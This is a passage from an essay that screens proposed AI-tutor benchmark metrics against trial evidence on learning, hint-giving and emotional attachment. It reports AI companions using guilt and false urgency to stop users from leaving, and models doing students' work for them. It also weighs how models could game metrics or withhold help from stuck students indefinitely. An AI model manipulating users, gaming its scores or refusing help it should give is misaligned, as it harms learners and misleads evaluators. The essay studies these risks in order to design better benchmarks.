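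The result might have arisen because one method was better for everyone, an explanation familiar from the learning-styles experiments. In the paper's simulations, difficulty runs from 0 to 3, and the fixed sequence has nine problems at level 0 and two each at levels 1, 2 and 3, so its average difficulty is (9 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 15 = 0.8. A version of the tutor without a language model chose much harder problems but hardly adapted to the student, averaging 2.71 for stronger students and 2.69 for weaker ones.

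If the fixed sequence at the school was similarly easy, some of the gain may have come from giving everyone harder practice. Researchers could test this by giving some students the sequence the tutor chose for a classmate. Those students would get practice that was just as hard on average but did not fit their own knowledge.

Even with this doubt, the case for adapting practice to what a student knows is strong enough to include a metric for it. Adapting *explanations* is a different behavior, and the trial doesn't directly support rewarding it, but a team could reasonably include a metric for it provisionally. Two existing benchmarks show how that second metric might work.

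Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, present 1,490 tutoring conversations in six science, math and computing subjects. In one of the three kinds of task, a student asks a question, receives an explanation and then asks a follow-up question that reveals a misunderstanding. The tested model has to address that misunderstanding. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for each conversation, based on the reply they considered ideal. An LLM judge marks each criterion as pass or fail, and the most important ones count five times as much as the others. Some criteria concern "student-level calibration," meaning whether the reply takes account of how much the student knows. (*TutorBench* is also the name of a different benchmark, introduced in *DeepTutor* (2026), which uses profiles of learners and a simulated student.)

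This design handles the user's trait well because the student's own question contains the evidence of what they don't understand. The scoring is also reliable. The judge agreed with human experts at a rate of 0.78, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with one another, 0.75. Models averaged only 47.2% on adaptive explanations in the original tests, but scores have risen since. On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, Muse Spark leads with 68.6% overall, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

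However, a good tutor could get a low score on TutorBench. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to encourage deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode scored lower partly because it often explained one part, asked the student a question and waited for an answer, while TutorBench grades a single reply. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is unsuited to such partial replies. Study mode's complete answers also met fewer criteria, and in one example it approved a wrong solution. But the scores can't show which version teaches better over a whole conversation.

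LongTutor (2026) covers a longer period, giving the tutor 199 records of a student's earlier work. It separately scores how well the tutor finds the relevant records, diagnoses the student's difficulty and teaches. *RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used LongTutor's 1,000 human-annotated cases to compare models on their own with the same models plus software that organizes the student's history or guides the model's work. The table shows how the added software changed the diagnosis score, in percentage points, and the teaching score, which an LLM judge assigns.

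| Model | Added software | Change in diagnosis | Change in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | DeepTutor | -10.3 | +0.78 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | RegulaTutor | -7.9 | +0.51 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | RegulaTutor | +0.9 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | RegulaTutor | +3.3 | -0.30 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex, a coding agent | +5.1 | -0.13 |
| Kimi-k3 | RegulaTutor | +7.7 | +0.70 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | RegulaTutor | +12.9 | +0.64 |

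In four of the seven comparisons, diagnosis and teaching scores moved in opposite directions. With DeepTutor, for example, DeepSeek-v4-pro got much worse at identifying what students had trouble with, but the judge rated its teaching much higher. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, and a tutor can sometimes explain a problem well without a correct diagnosis. Still, a high teaching score from a judge is poor evidence that the tutor has adapted to what the student knows. LongTutor scores diagnosis separately, so its results show a discrepancy that a teaching score alone would hide.

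A well-supported metric can also go wrong when developers train on it. In Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's experiment, the tutor that repeated one activity five times had learned to fit its support to students' prior knowledge one choice at a time. A team that rewards adaptation to prior knowledge should therefore grade a whole lesson or conversation instead of averaging separate choices.

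### Using words and pictures together

The third replacement is "The tutor uses words and pictures together." It keeps the useful part of many lessons for "visual learners" but doesn't sort students by style. The outcome is still learning, but the behavior doesn't depend on any student trait, so an experiment only has to show that the combination works better than words alone, not that there is a crossover.

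The psychologist Richard Mayer, whose experiments with Massa found no benefit from matching, is best known for showing that people generally learn more from words and pictures than from words alone. The effect of 0.70 that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger cite is only the advantage of accompanying pictures with speech rather than written text. It supports a tutor that talks through a diagram, but a team shouldn't use it to predict how much a diagram in a text chat would help.

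The wording also needs work. A tutor could satisfy "words and pictures together" by adding a decorative cartoon to every answer, and a model trained on the metric might learn to do so. "Adds an accurate picture when it shows something that is hard to explain in words" is harder to grade but closer to what helps. The picture also needs a text description for students who can't see it. With those changes, a team could admit the metric. The metric would need new scenarios and probably a new judge, since TutorBench, for example, includes images of students' work but doesn't test pictures that the tutor makes.

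### How much evidence to demand

Evidence for a behavior is never complete, so a team has to decide how much is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, then requiring more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Claims about medical triage would need strict conditions and independent replication, while claims about puzzle games would need much less. They also recommend publishing the reasons for each decision.

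A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that the behavior helps, b the benefit if it does, h the harm if it doesn't, and c the cost of including the metric, such as writing scenarios and leaving out something else. The team should admit the metric if

p × b > (1 - p) × h + c

which is the same as

p > (h + c) / (b + h)

Suppose b = 5, h = 1 and c = 0.5, in whatever units the team chooses. The threshold is then 1.5 / 6 = 0.25, so the team should admit a behavior with only a 30% chance of helping. The threshold rises as the possible harm grows or the possible benefit shrinks.

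| Benefit (b) | Harm (h) | Cost (c) | Admit if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Matching had a 10% starting chance in the earlier comparison of a simulated test with a real experiment. That is below 25%, so the rule rejects the metric. A favorable result from an experiment of the kind described there would raise the chance to 64%, and the rule would admit the metric. An unfavorable result would lower the chance to about 2%.

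But 5 is probably too high an estimate of the benefit of matching, since even the more favorable meta-analysis found only a small average effect. If the benefit is 1, the threshold is 0.75, and a single favorable experiment wouldn't be enough.

The rule depends on honest estimates. A panel of teachers who hadn't read the experiments might put p at 0.9, because about 90% of educators believe in matching, and the metric would then pass under every set of numbers in the table. The team should estimate p only after reading the research, and should account for h being larger when a behavior is easy to train, as in Haupt and colleagues' model.

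The rule also treats a behavior as either helpful or not, but the same behavior may help some people and harm others. In that case, b and h should describe the average effect on everyone who uses the tutor, and the team should check separately whether any group does badly.

### Trials are slower than model releases

Benchmark designers may object that they can't wait for experiments. A trial can take five months, and a company may replace the model before it ends.

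The screen, however, needs evidence about a behavior, and that evidence can remain useful after many models have been replaced. Once researchers have shown that fitting practice to a student's knowledge helps, they can use a benchmark to check each new model for that behavior in a day. *MathTutorBench* (2025) divides the work in this way. It describes its benchmark as a quick, cheap way to compare tutoring models, not as a replacement for human studies of learning.

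A team can also use research on human teachers, and often has to. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* covers 88 studies of AI tutoring, of which 76 offer evidence about the quality of the teaching or something stronger. Only 10 measured how much people learned, and only one measured whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others had different aims, so these counts aren't a failure rate. But a team that accepted only long-term trials of AI tutors would have almost no behaviors to reward.

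Evidence from classrooms may not carry over to AI, so the screen checks real use separately. Students may ignore an AI tutor's good advice or never ask for it. The same survey cites a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, didn't automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations. New models can also change the behavior, for example by drawing better diagrams. A team should ask for a new trial when the behavior or how people use it has changed, but it doesn't need one for every release.

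A related objection is that students' results are too noisy to be useful. *Beyond Benchmarking* (Yuan and Hu, 2025) points out that many things besides tutoring affect how students perform. Yuan and Hu instead had three models write guidance based on one student's answers to a data structures quiz, and Gemini chose the better guidance in 30 comparisons. GPT-4o beat GLM-4.5 in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other. Yuan and Hu say that Gemini's choices don't establish which guidance is educationally better.

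A student's grades alone do reveal little about a tutor. But random assignment solves much of this problem, and researchers can reduce the remaining chance variation by testing more students. Repeating Gemini's comparison would only give a more precise estimate of Gemini's judgments.

### Untested does not mean false

A screen that requires evidence will sometimes reject a behavior that works. This is most likely for behaviors that are hard to study, such as ways of helping students with unusual difficulties.

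When trials are scarce, a team can draw on published case studies, as *TutorCaseBench* (2026) does. It tests how AI tutors respond to challenging behavior from students with learning and behavioral difficulties, and it bases its 923 conversations and its grading criteria on case studies from education, psychology and special education. A designer therefore can't reward a strategy that sounds right unless somebody has documented it. Case studies rarely show what would have happened without the strategy, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they can still justify provisional admission when the strategy is unlikely to do harm.

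The decision rule can also show when an untested behavior deserves a trial. Suppose a behavior has a 10% chance of helping, and the other numbers are those that gave a threshold of 0.25. Admitting it now has an expected value of 0.10 × 5 - 0.90 × 1 - 0.5 = -0.9, so the team should leave it out. But if a trial could settle whether the behavior helps, the team would admit it only if it did, for an expected value of 0.10 × (5 - 0.5) = 0.45. The trial would be worth running if it cost less than 0.45.

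For a behavior with a 30% chance, admission has an expected value of 0.30 × 5 - 0.70 × 1 - 0.5 = 0.3, and a decisive trial would raise it to 0.30 × 4.5 = 1.35. The trial is worth up to 1.05, more than twice its value for the behavior the team rejected. Provisional admission should therefore come with a plan to test the behavior. Otherwise the metric may stay in the benchmark for years because nobody tested it.

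The same reasoning applies to largely untested versions of matching, such as those based on Kolb's scheme. Leaving them out of a benchmark only means that developers don't get points for them yet. Anyone can still study them, and a tutor can still try them.

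## Two harder cases, withholding answers and avoiding emotional attachment

Learning styles are an easy test case for a screening procedure, because psychologists had studied them for decades before anyone built an AI tutor on a language model. Benchmark teams will more often face behaviors with newer and less consistent evidence. For example, current benchmarks already reward models for giving students hints instead of answers, and for avoiding pet names and attempts to keep users talking.

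### Hints instead of answers

Models often do students' analytical work for them, which helps explain why learning was the weakest area in ImpactBench. In one conversation described by MIT Media Lab, a model began by asking a student for ideas and ended up writing a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. When the user was a teenager, models were also 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer steps the user could attempt alone.

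The best-known evidence for withholding answers is a randomized trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, grades 9 to 11, at a large high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practiced math problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help.

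During practice, one group could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4. The researchers told it to give hints without directly giving the answer and supplied it with teachers' advice on common mistakes, as Edutopia explains. A third group had no AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
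|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. If a benchmark had scored the two tutors by how well students did on the practice problems, both would have looked much better than no AI, although neither group did better on the exam than students without AI.

The trial is good evidence that a tutor with safeguards does less harm than a chatbot that gives students the answers. It doesn't show that students learn more from hints than from a textbook. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and used teachers' advice, so some of its advantage over GPT Base may have come from the advice.

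### Two newer trials with opposite results

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate. All of the participants had failed a similar problem at the start. Each of them tried three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

- the correct answer
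- the correct answer and a standard explanation
- the same answer and explanation, plus an AI's explanation of any mistake the participant had made
- a conversation with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions

If a participant still hadn't found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it.

The researchers had predicted that the questions wouldn't improve learning. But on harder versions of the practice problems, participants who got the questions scored 9 percentage points higher than those who read explanations, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the questions gave no advantage on the two other test questions. Explaining a participant's own mistake, which a benchmark might well reward as personalization, was not measurably better than giving the standard explanation.

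Practice also took longer with the questioning tutor, averaging 13.3 minutes compared with about 7 minutes with explanations. In the extra six minutes, participants who got explanations could have tried two or three more problems. The trial therefore doesn't show that questioning is the best use of a student's time.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*. They gave 199 US college students 13 tasks about the benefits of combining words and pictures. After a wrong answer, one group received encouragement and hints, and saw the correct answer only if they continued to struggle. The other group immediately saw the correct answer and an explanation.

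After adjustment for scores on an earlier test, the students who saw the answer immediately averaged 11.24 out of 20 on the final test, compared with 10.40 for those who got hints first. The difference is about 0.33 standard deviations.

Students who got hints first nevertheless felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. An LLM judge that rewarded encouragement and support for independence would probably have given a higher score to the method that taught them less.

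| Trial | Comparison | Result on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints, compared with no AI | About the same |
| Asher and colleagues | Guiding questions, compared with explanations | 0.24 higher on practiced skills |
| Cao and colleagues | Hints first, compared with the answer at once | 0.33 lower |

The last two results differ by 0.57 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.19 given the group sizes. If withholding had the same true effect in both trials, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. The effect therefore probably depends on how the tutor withholds the answer or on what the student is learning.

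### When withholding helps

One plausible explanation is that it matters whether the student has already tried the problem. Students with GPT Base could ask for a solution before doing any work. In the two newer trials, everyone had to attempt a problem before receiving feedback, so even the students who saw the answer immediately had practiced first.

In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming recommends a similar rule, that students do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor or critic. Deming read 75 studies of AI in education, mostly randomized trials, and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The tally covers many uses of AI, so it can't show whether trying first explains the positive results.

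Direct tests of the rule are less encouraging. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research for Stanford University in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which Education Week covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 (about 3%) provided strong evidence about cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 used randomized trials or similar designs, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence.

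Three of the trials in the review concern when a tutor should help:

- Singh and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in learning among 97 graduate students who got AI hints on demand, got them only after writing their own, or got none.
- Rai and colleagues (2026) found that 90 programming students learned about as much whether the tutor offered help or waited for them to ask.
- Rotter and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to decide when 105 university students in Spain could use a chatbot. These students did better than students with unlimited access, but not significantly better than students with no access.

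These trials were small. If Singh and colleagues' three groups were about equal in size, their trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a smaller chance of detecting a smaller effect. Trying first could still have a worthwhile benefit that the trials missed.

The Stanford team has become more cautious about tutors that withhold answers. In the first edition of the review, published in March 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues wrote that tools with teaching safeguards showed more promise than general-purpose AI. In the November edition, the team contrasted Cao and colleagues' result with Bastani and colleagues' and concluded that educational tools are not inherently more effective.

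### For whom withholding helps

A tutor might do better to question students who know a lot and explain things to beginners. But to justify treating the two groups differently, researchers would need to find a crossover, as with learning styles: stronger students would have to learn more from questions, and beginners more from explanations. Asher and colleagues checked whether participants' earlier scores changed the effect on learning and found no sign that they did. However, everyone in the trial was a beginner, so it provides little evidence about stronger students.

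Walker and colleagues also describe an eight-week trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers used Google's Guided Learning, a version of Gemini that prompts students step by step, in half their math lessons. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons. Students who started out ahead gained more, but those who started out behind also gained, so this is not evidence of a crossover. The lessons also included work in pairs and class discussions, so the trial can't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

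A student's situation may matter more than what kind of student they are. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages for human tutors to check. Students who got this help answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students whose tutors worked without AI and 56.2% for students who got only a fixed hint.

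But the tutors noticed that some students became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions after they had found the answer. One tutor said that students sometimes "lost complete interest in the question," so the tutor had to override the model. A metric that simply rewarded asking more questions would favor LearnLM's draft over the tutor's correction.

### A better metric for withholding answers

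The scoring claim is well supported for withholding answers because a grader can see whether the tutor gave the answer. Some cases are hard to judge, since a very specific hint can amount to an answer. The attribute claim is barely relevant, because the tutor needs to know only what the student is trying to do and has already tried.

The transfer claim is unresolved. Benchmarks can supply a simulated student who keeps replying to hints, but real students often don't reply, and a hint can't help a student who never asks for one. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. In sessions where students made mistakes, they typically turned to the tutor 17% of the time. Only about one in seven of their messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Test scores rose by a modest 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per year, about the same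 as for Khan Academy practice without generative AI.

The evidence partly supports the benefit claim. A tutor that does the practice for the student can reduce learning, but the evidence doesn't show that hints are better than a clear explanation after the student has made an honest attempt. Neither of the newer trials tested a tutor that *never* gives the answer, since both systems eventually revealed it.

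"The tutor withholds the answer" is therefore too broad for a metric. A model could pass by refusing to help a student who has been stuck for twenty minutes. A benchmark team could use three narrower metrics instead:

- "When a student is practicing a skill, the tutor does not solve the problem before the student has tried it." The team could admit this one under the heading "leaves the practice to the student," which doesn't promise better test scores.
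- "After a failed attempt, the tutor asks guiding questions before giving the answer." The team should admit this only provisionally, because the trials disagree.
- "The tutor explains the answer if the student remains stuck, and moves on once the student has solved the problem." This is also provisional, but it keeps a model from getting a high score by withholding help indefinitely.

All three should apply only when the user wants to learn. An adult who asks for a spreadsheet formula at work may have no interest in practicing. The test should include some users like this, so that a tutor that withholds answers from everyone scores badly.

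### Pet names and requests to keep talking

The other case is avoiding emotional attachment. In emotional conversations, models in ImpactBench often encouraged healthy coping. But they avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time, and avoided pet names and terms of endearment only 13.3% of the time.

These figures may rest on few conversations. Six scenarios and ten models give 60 conversations per metric. The 1.7% and 13.3% figures match one and eight passes out of 60, so each probably describes a single metric. The 26.7 percentage point difference between teenagers and adults on offering steps would be eight conversations out of 30.

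The simulated users also deliberately pressured the models, so the results don't show that chatbots use pet names like "sweetheart" with most people. A pass rate near zero could also reflect a criterion that is too broad. "Would you like to talk about what happened?" invites a user to continue, but a good friend or a nurse would ask the same question. MIT Media Lab notes that several of its definitions are still under review.

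A team that rewards avoiding these behaviors presumably hopes to keep people from becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. There is evidence that dependence is a real concern, but much less evidence that these particular words cause it.

### What heavy use can and cannot show

The research that MIT Media Lab cites on the risks of AI includes *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomized trial in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

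People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialize less with other people. This held for every kind of voice and conversation. But participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so this result is only a correlation. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might use chatbots more, or both might be true.

The randomized comparisons are better evidence about cause, and they don't support a simple rule that a more emotional chatbot makes people more dependent. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but these advantages shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

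The trial did not vary pet names or requests to keep talking. Counting pet names in ordinary conversations would not show whether they make users more dependent. Suppose a chatbot uses one pet name every ten messages, and the pet names have no effect. Someone who sends 200 messages a day would see 20 pet names, while someone who sends 20 messages would see two. If heavy users are more dependent for some other reason, dependent people will still see more pet names.

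### Experiments that changed the chatbot's behavior

Some experiments have come closer by changing what the chatbot does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Many of the replies used tactics to keep the user there, such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

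This is strong evidence that some ways of soliciting engagement work. But the experiments measured only what people did right after saying goodbye, so they don't show whether these methods cause lasting dependence.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer-term effects in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and tested the different versions with more than 3,500 people. Over a month, relationship-seeking AI produced growing signs of attachment, but the month of use brought no clear benefit to people's psychological or social health. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. But relationship-seeking includes many behaviors, and the result doesn't show how much pet names contribute.

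Warmth can also help. Walker and colleagues describe a two-week trial by Chan and colleagues (2026), in which 134 university students either wrote in a journal or discussed their social problems with one of three AI companions. All three companions increased students' confidence in social situations. The one that offered affirmation increased positive feelings the most, while the one that asked empathic questions reduced negative feelings the most.

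In another trial in the review (Cachia et al., 2025), 486 undergraduates either used an AI well-being app for six weeks or carried on as usual. The app reduced loneliness and improved resilience, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Neither trial tested pet names or requests to keep talking, but both suggest that a metric could do harm if training on it made models cold or stopped them from asking caring questions.

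### A better metric for emotional attachment

The evidence differs between the two behaviors, so a benchmark team should score them separately.

| Claim | Avoiding pet names | Not soliciting continued conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Supported: the words are easy to spot | Open: pressure is hard to tell from ordinary concern |
| Attribute | Not needed if the rule is the same for everyone | Not needed if the rule is the same for everyone |
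| Benefit | Open | Partly supported: pressure at a goodbye prolongs use, but its effect on dependence is unknown |
| Transfer | Open: apps have their own personas and memory | Open for the same reason |

The attribute claim would matter if a chatbot avoided endearments only with people it classified as vulnerable, because the team would then need evidence that it could identify those people from conversation. A single rule for all adults, with a stricter one for users known to be teenagers, avoids this problem.

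For solicitation, a better metric is "When a user wants to end the conversation, the model does not use guilt, false urgency or claims about its own loneliness to keep them there." The team can admit this metric under "respects the user's decision to leave." Respecting that decision, like honoring a request for a diagram, has value even if it never reduces dependence, because people should be able to leave a conversation without being manipulated. The metric also allows helpful follow-up questions, and it should not penalize a model that asks someone in immediate danger to stay in the chat while they call for help.

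For pet names, the wording could be "The model does not use terms of endearment that the user has not invited," which allows for role-play and for users who like being called "dear." The team should label the metric provisional and put it under a heading such as "keeps a professional tone." A heading such as "prevents emotional dependence" would imply a benefit that nobody has shown for this behavior.

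### Acting before the evidence is in

There is a reasonable argument for rewarding some behaviors before anyone has shown that they help. MIT Media Lab points out that evidence about AI's effects on people comes largely after harms have emerged. More than a billion people use AI, so even a rare harm could affect many of them while researchers run trials. Dependence may also be hard to reverse, whereas a developer can fairly easily stop a model from using pet names.

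The argument is strongest when the precaution burdens users little. Under the decision rule for admitting metrics, a possible benefit of 5, a harm of 0.2 and a cost of 0.5 would justify a metric with only a 14% chance of helping. Avoiding uninvited pet names may well fit those numbers. Always withholding answers doesn't fit them, because students in Cao and colleagues' study learned less when they had to wait.

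Precaution can't fully replace evidence, because people can make a precautionary argument for almost anything. A supporter of learning styles could say that children might be suffering from mismatched lessons while researchers wait for better experiments. But matching can also deprive "auditory" students of useful diagrams, and researchers have already run many of the relevant experiments. A precautionary metric is justified only if the behavior could plausibly cause harm, users would lose little if the worry were mistaken, and there is no good evidence that it is mistaken.

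Developers might also change a model's wording without stopping it from encouraging emotional attachment. A model could stop calling users "sweetheart" and still tell them that nobody else understands them so well. Its score would improve, and parents reading an AI Nutrition Label might think it had become safer. This is a good reason to leave provisional metrics out of public grades.

A developer could test whether pet names matter by randomly assigning consenting adults to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they use them. After a few months, researchers would compare the groups' loneliness, time with other people and difficulty going without the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,570 people in each group, a tiny share of a large chatbot's users. Such a trial would be much harder to justify with teenagers,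 so the case for precaution is stronger for them.
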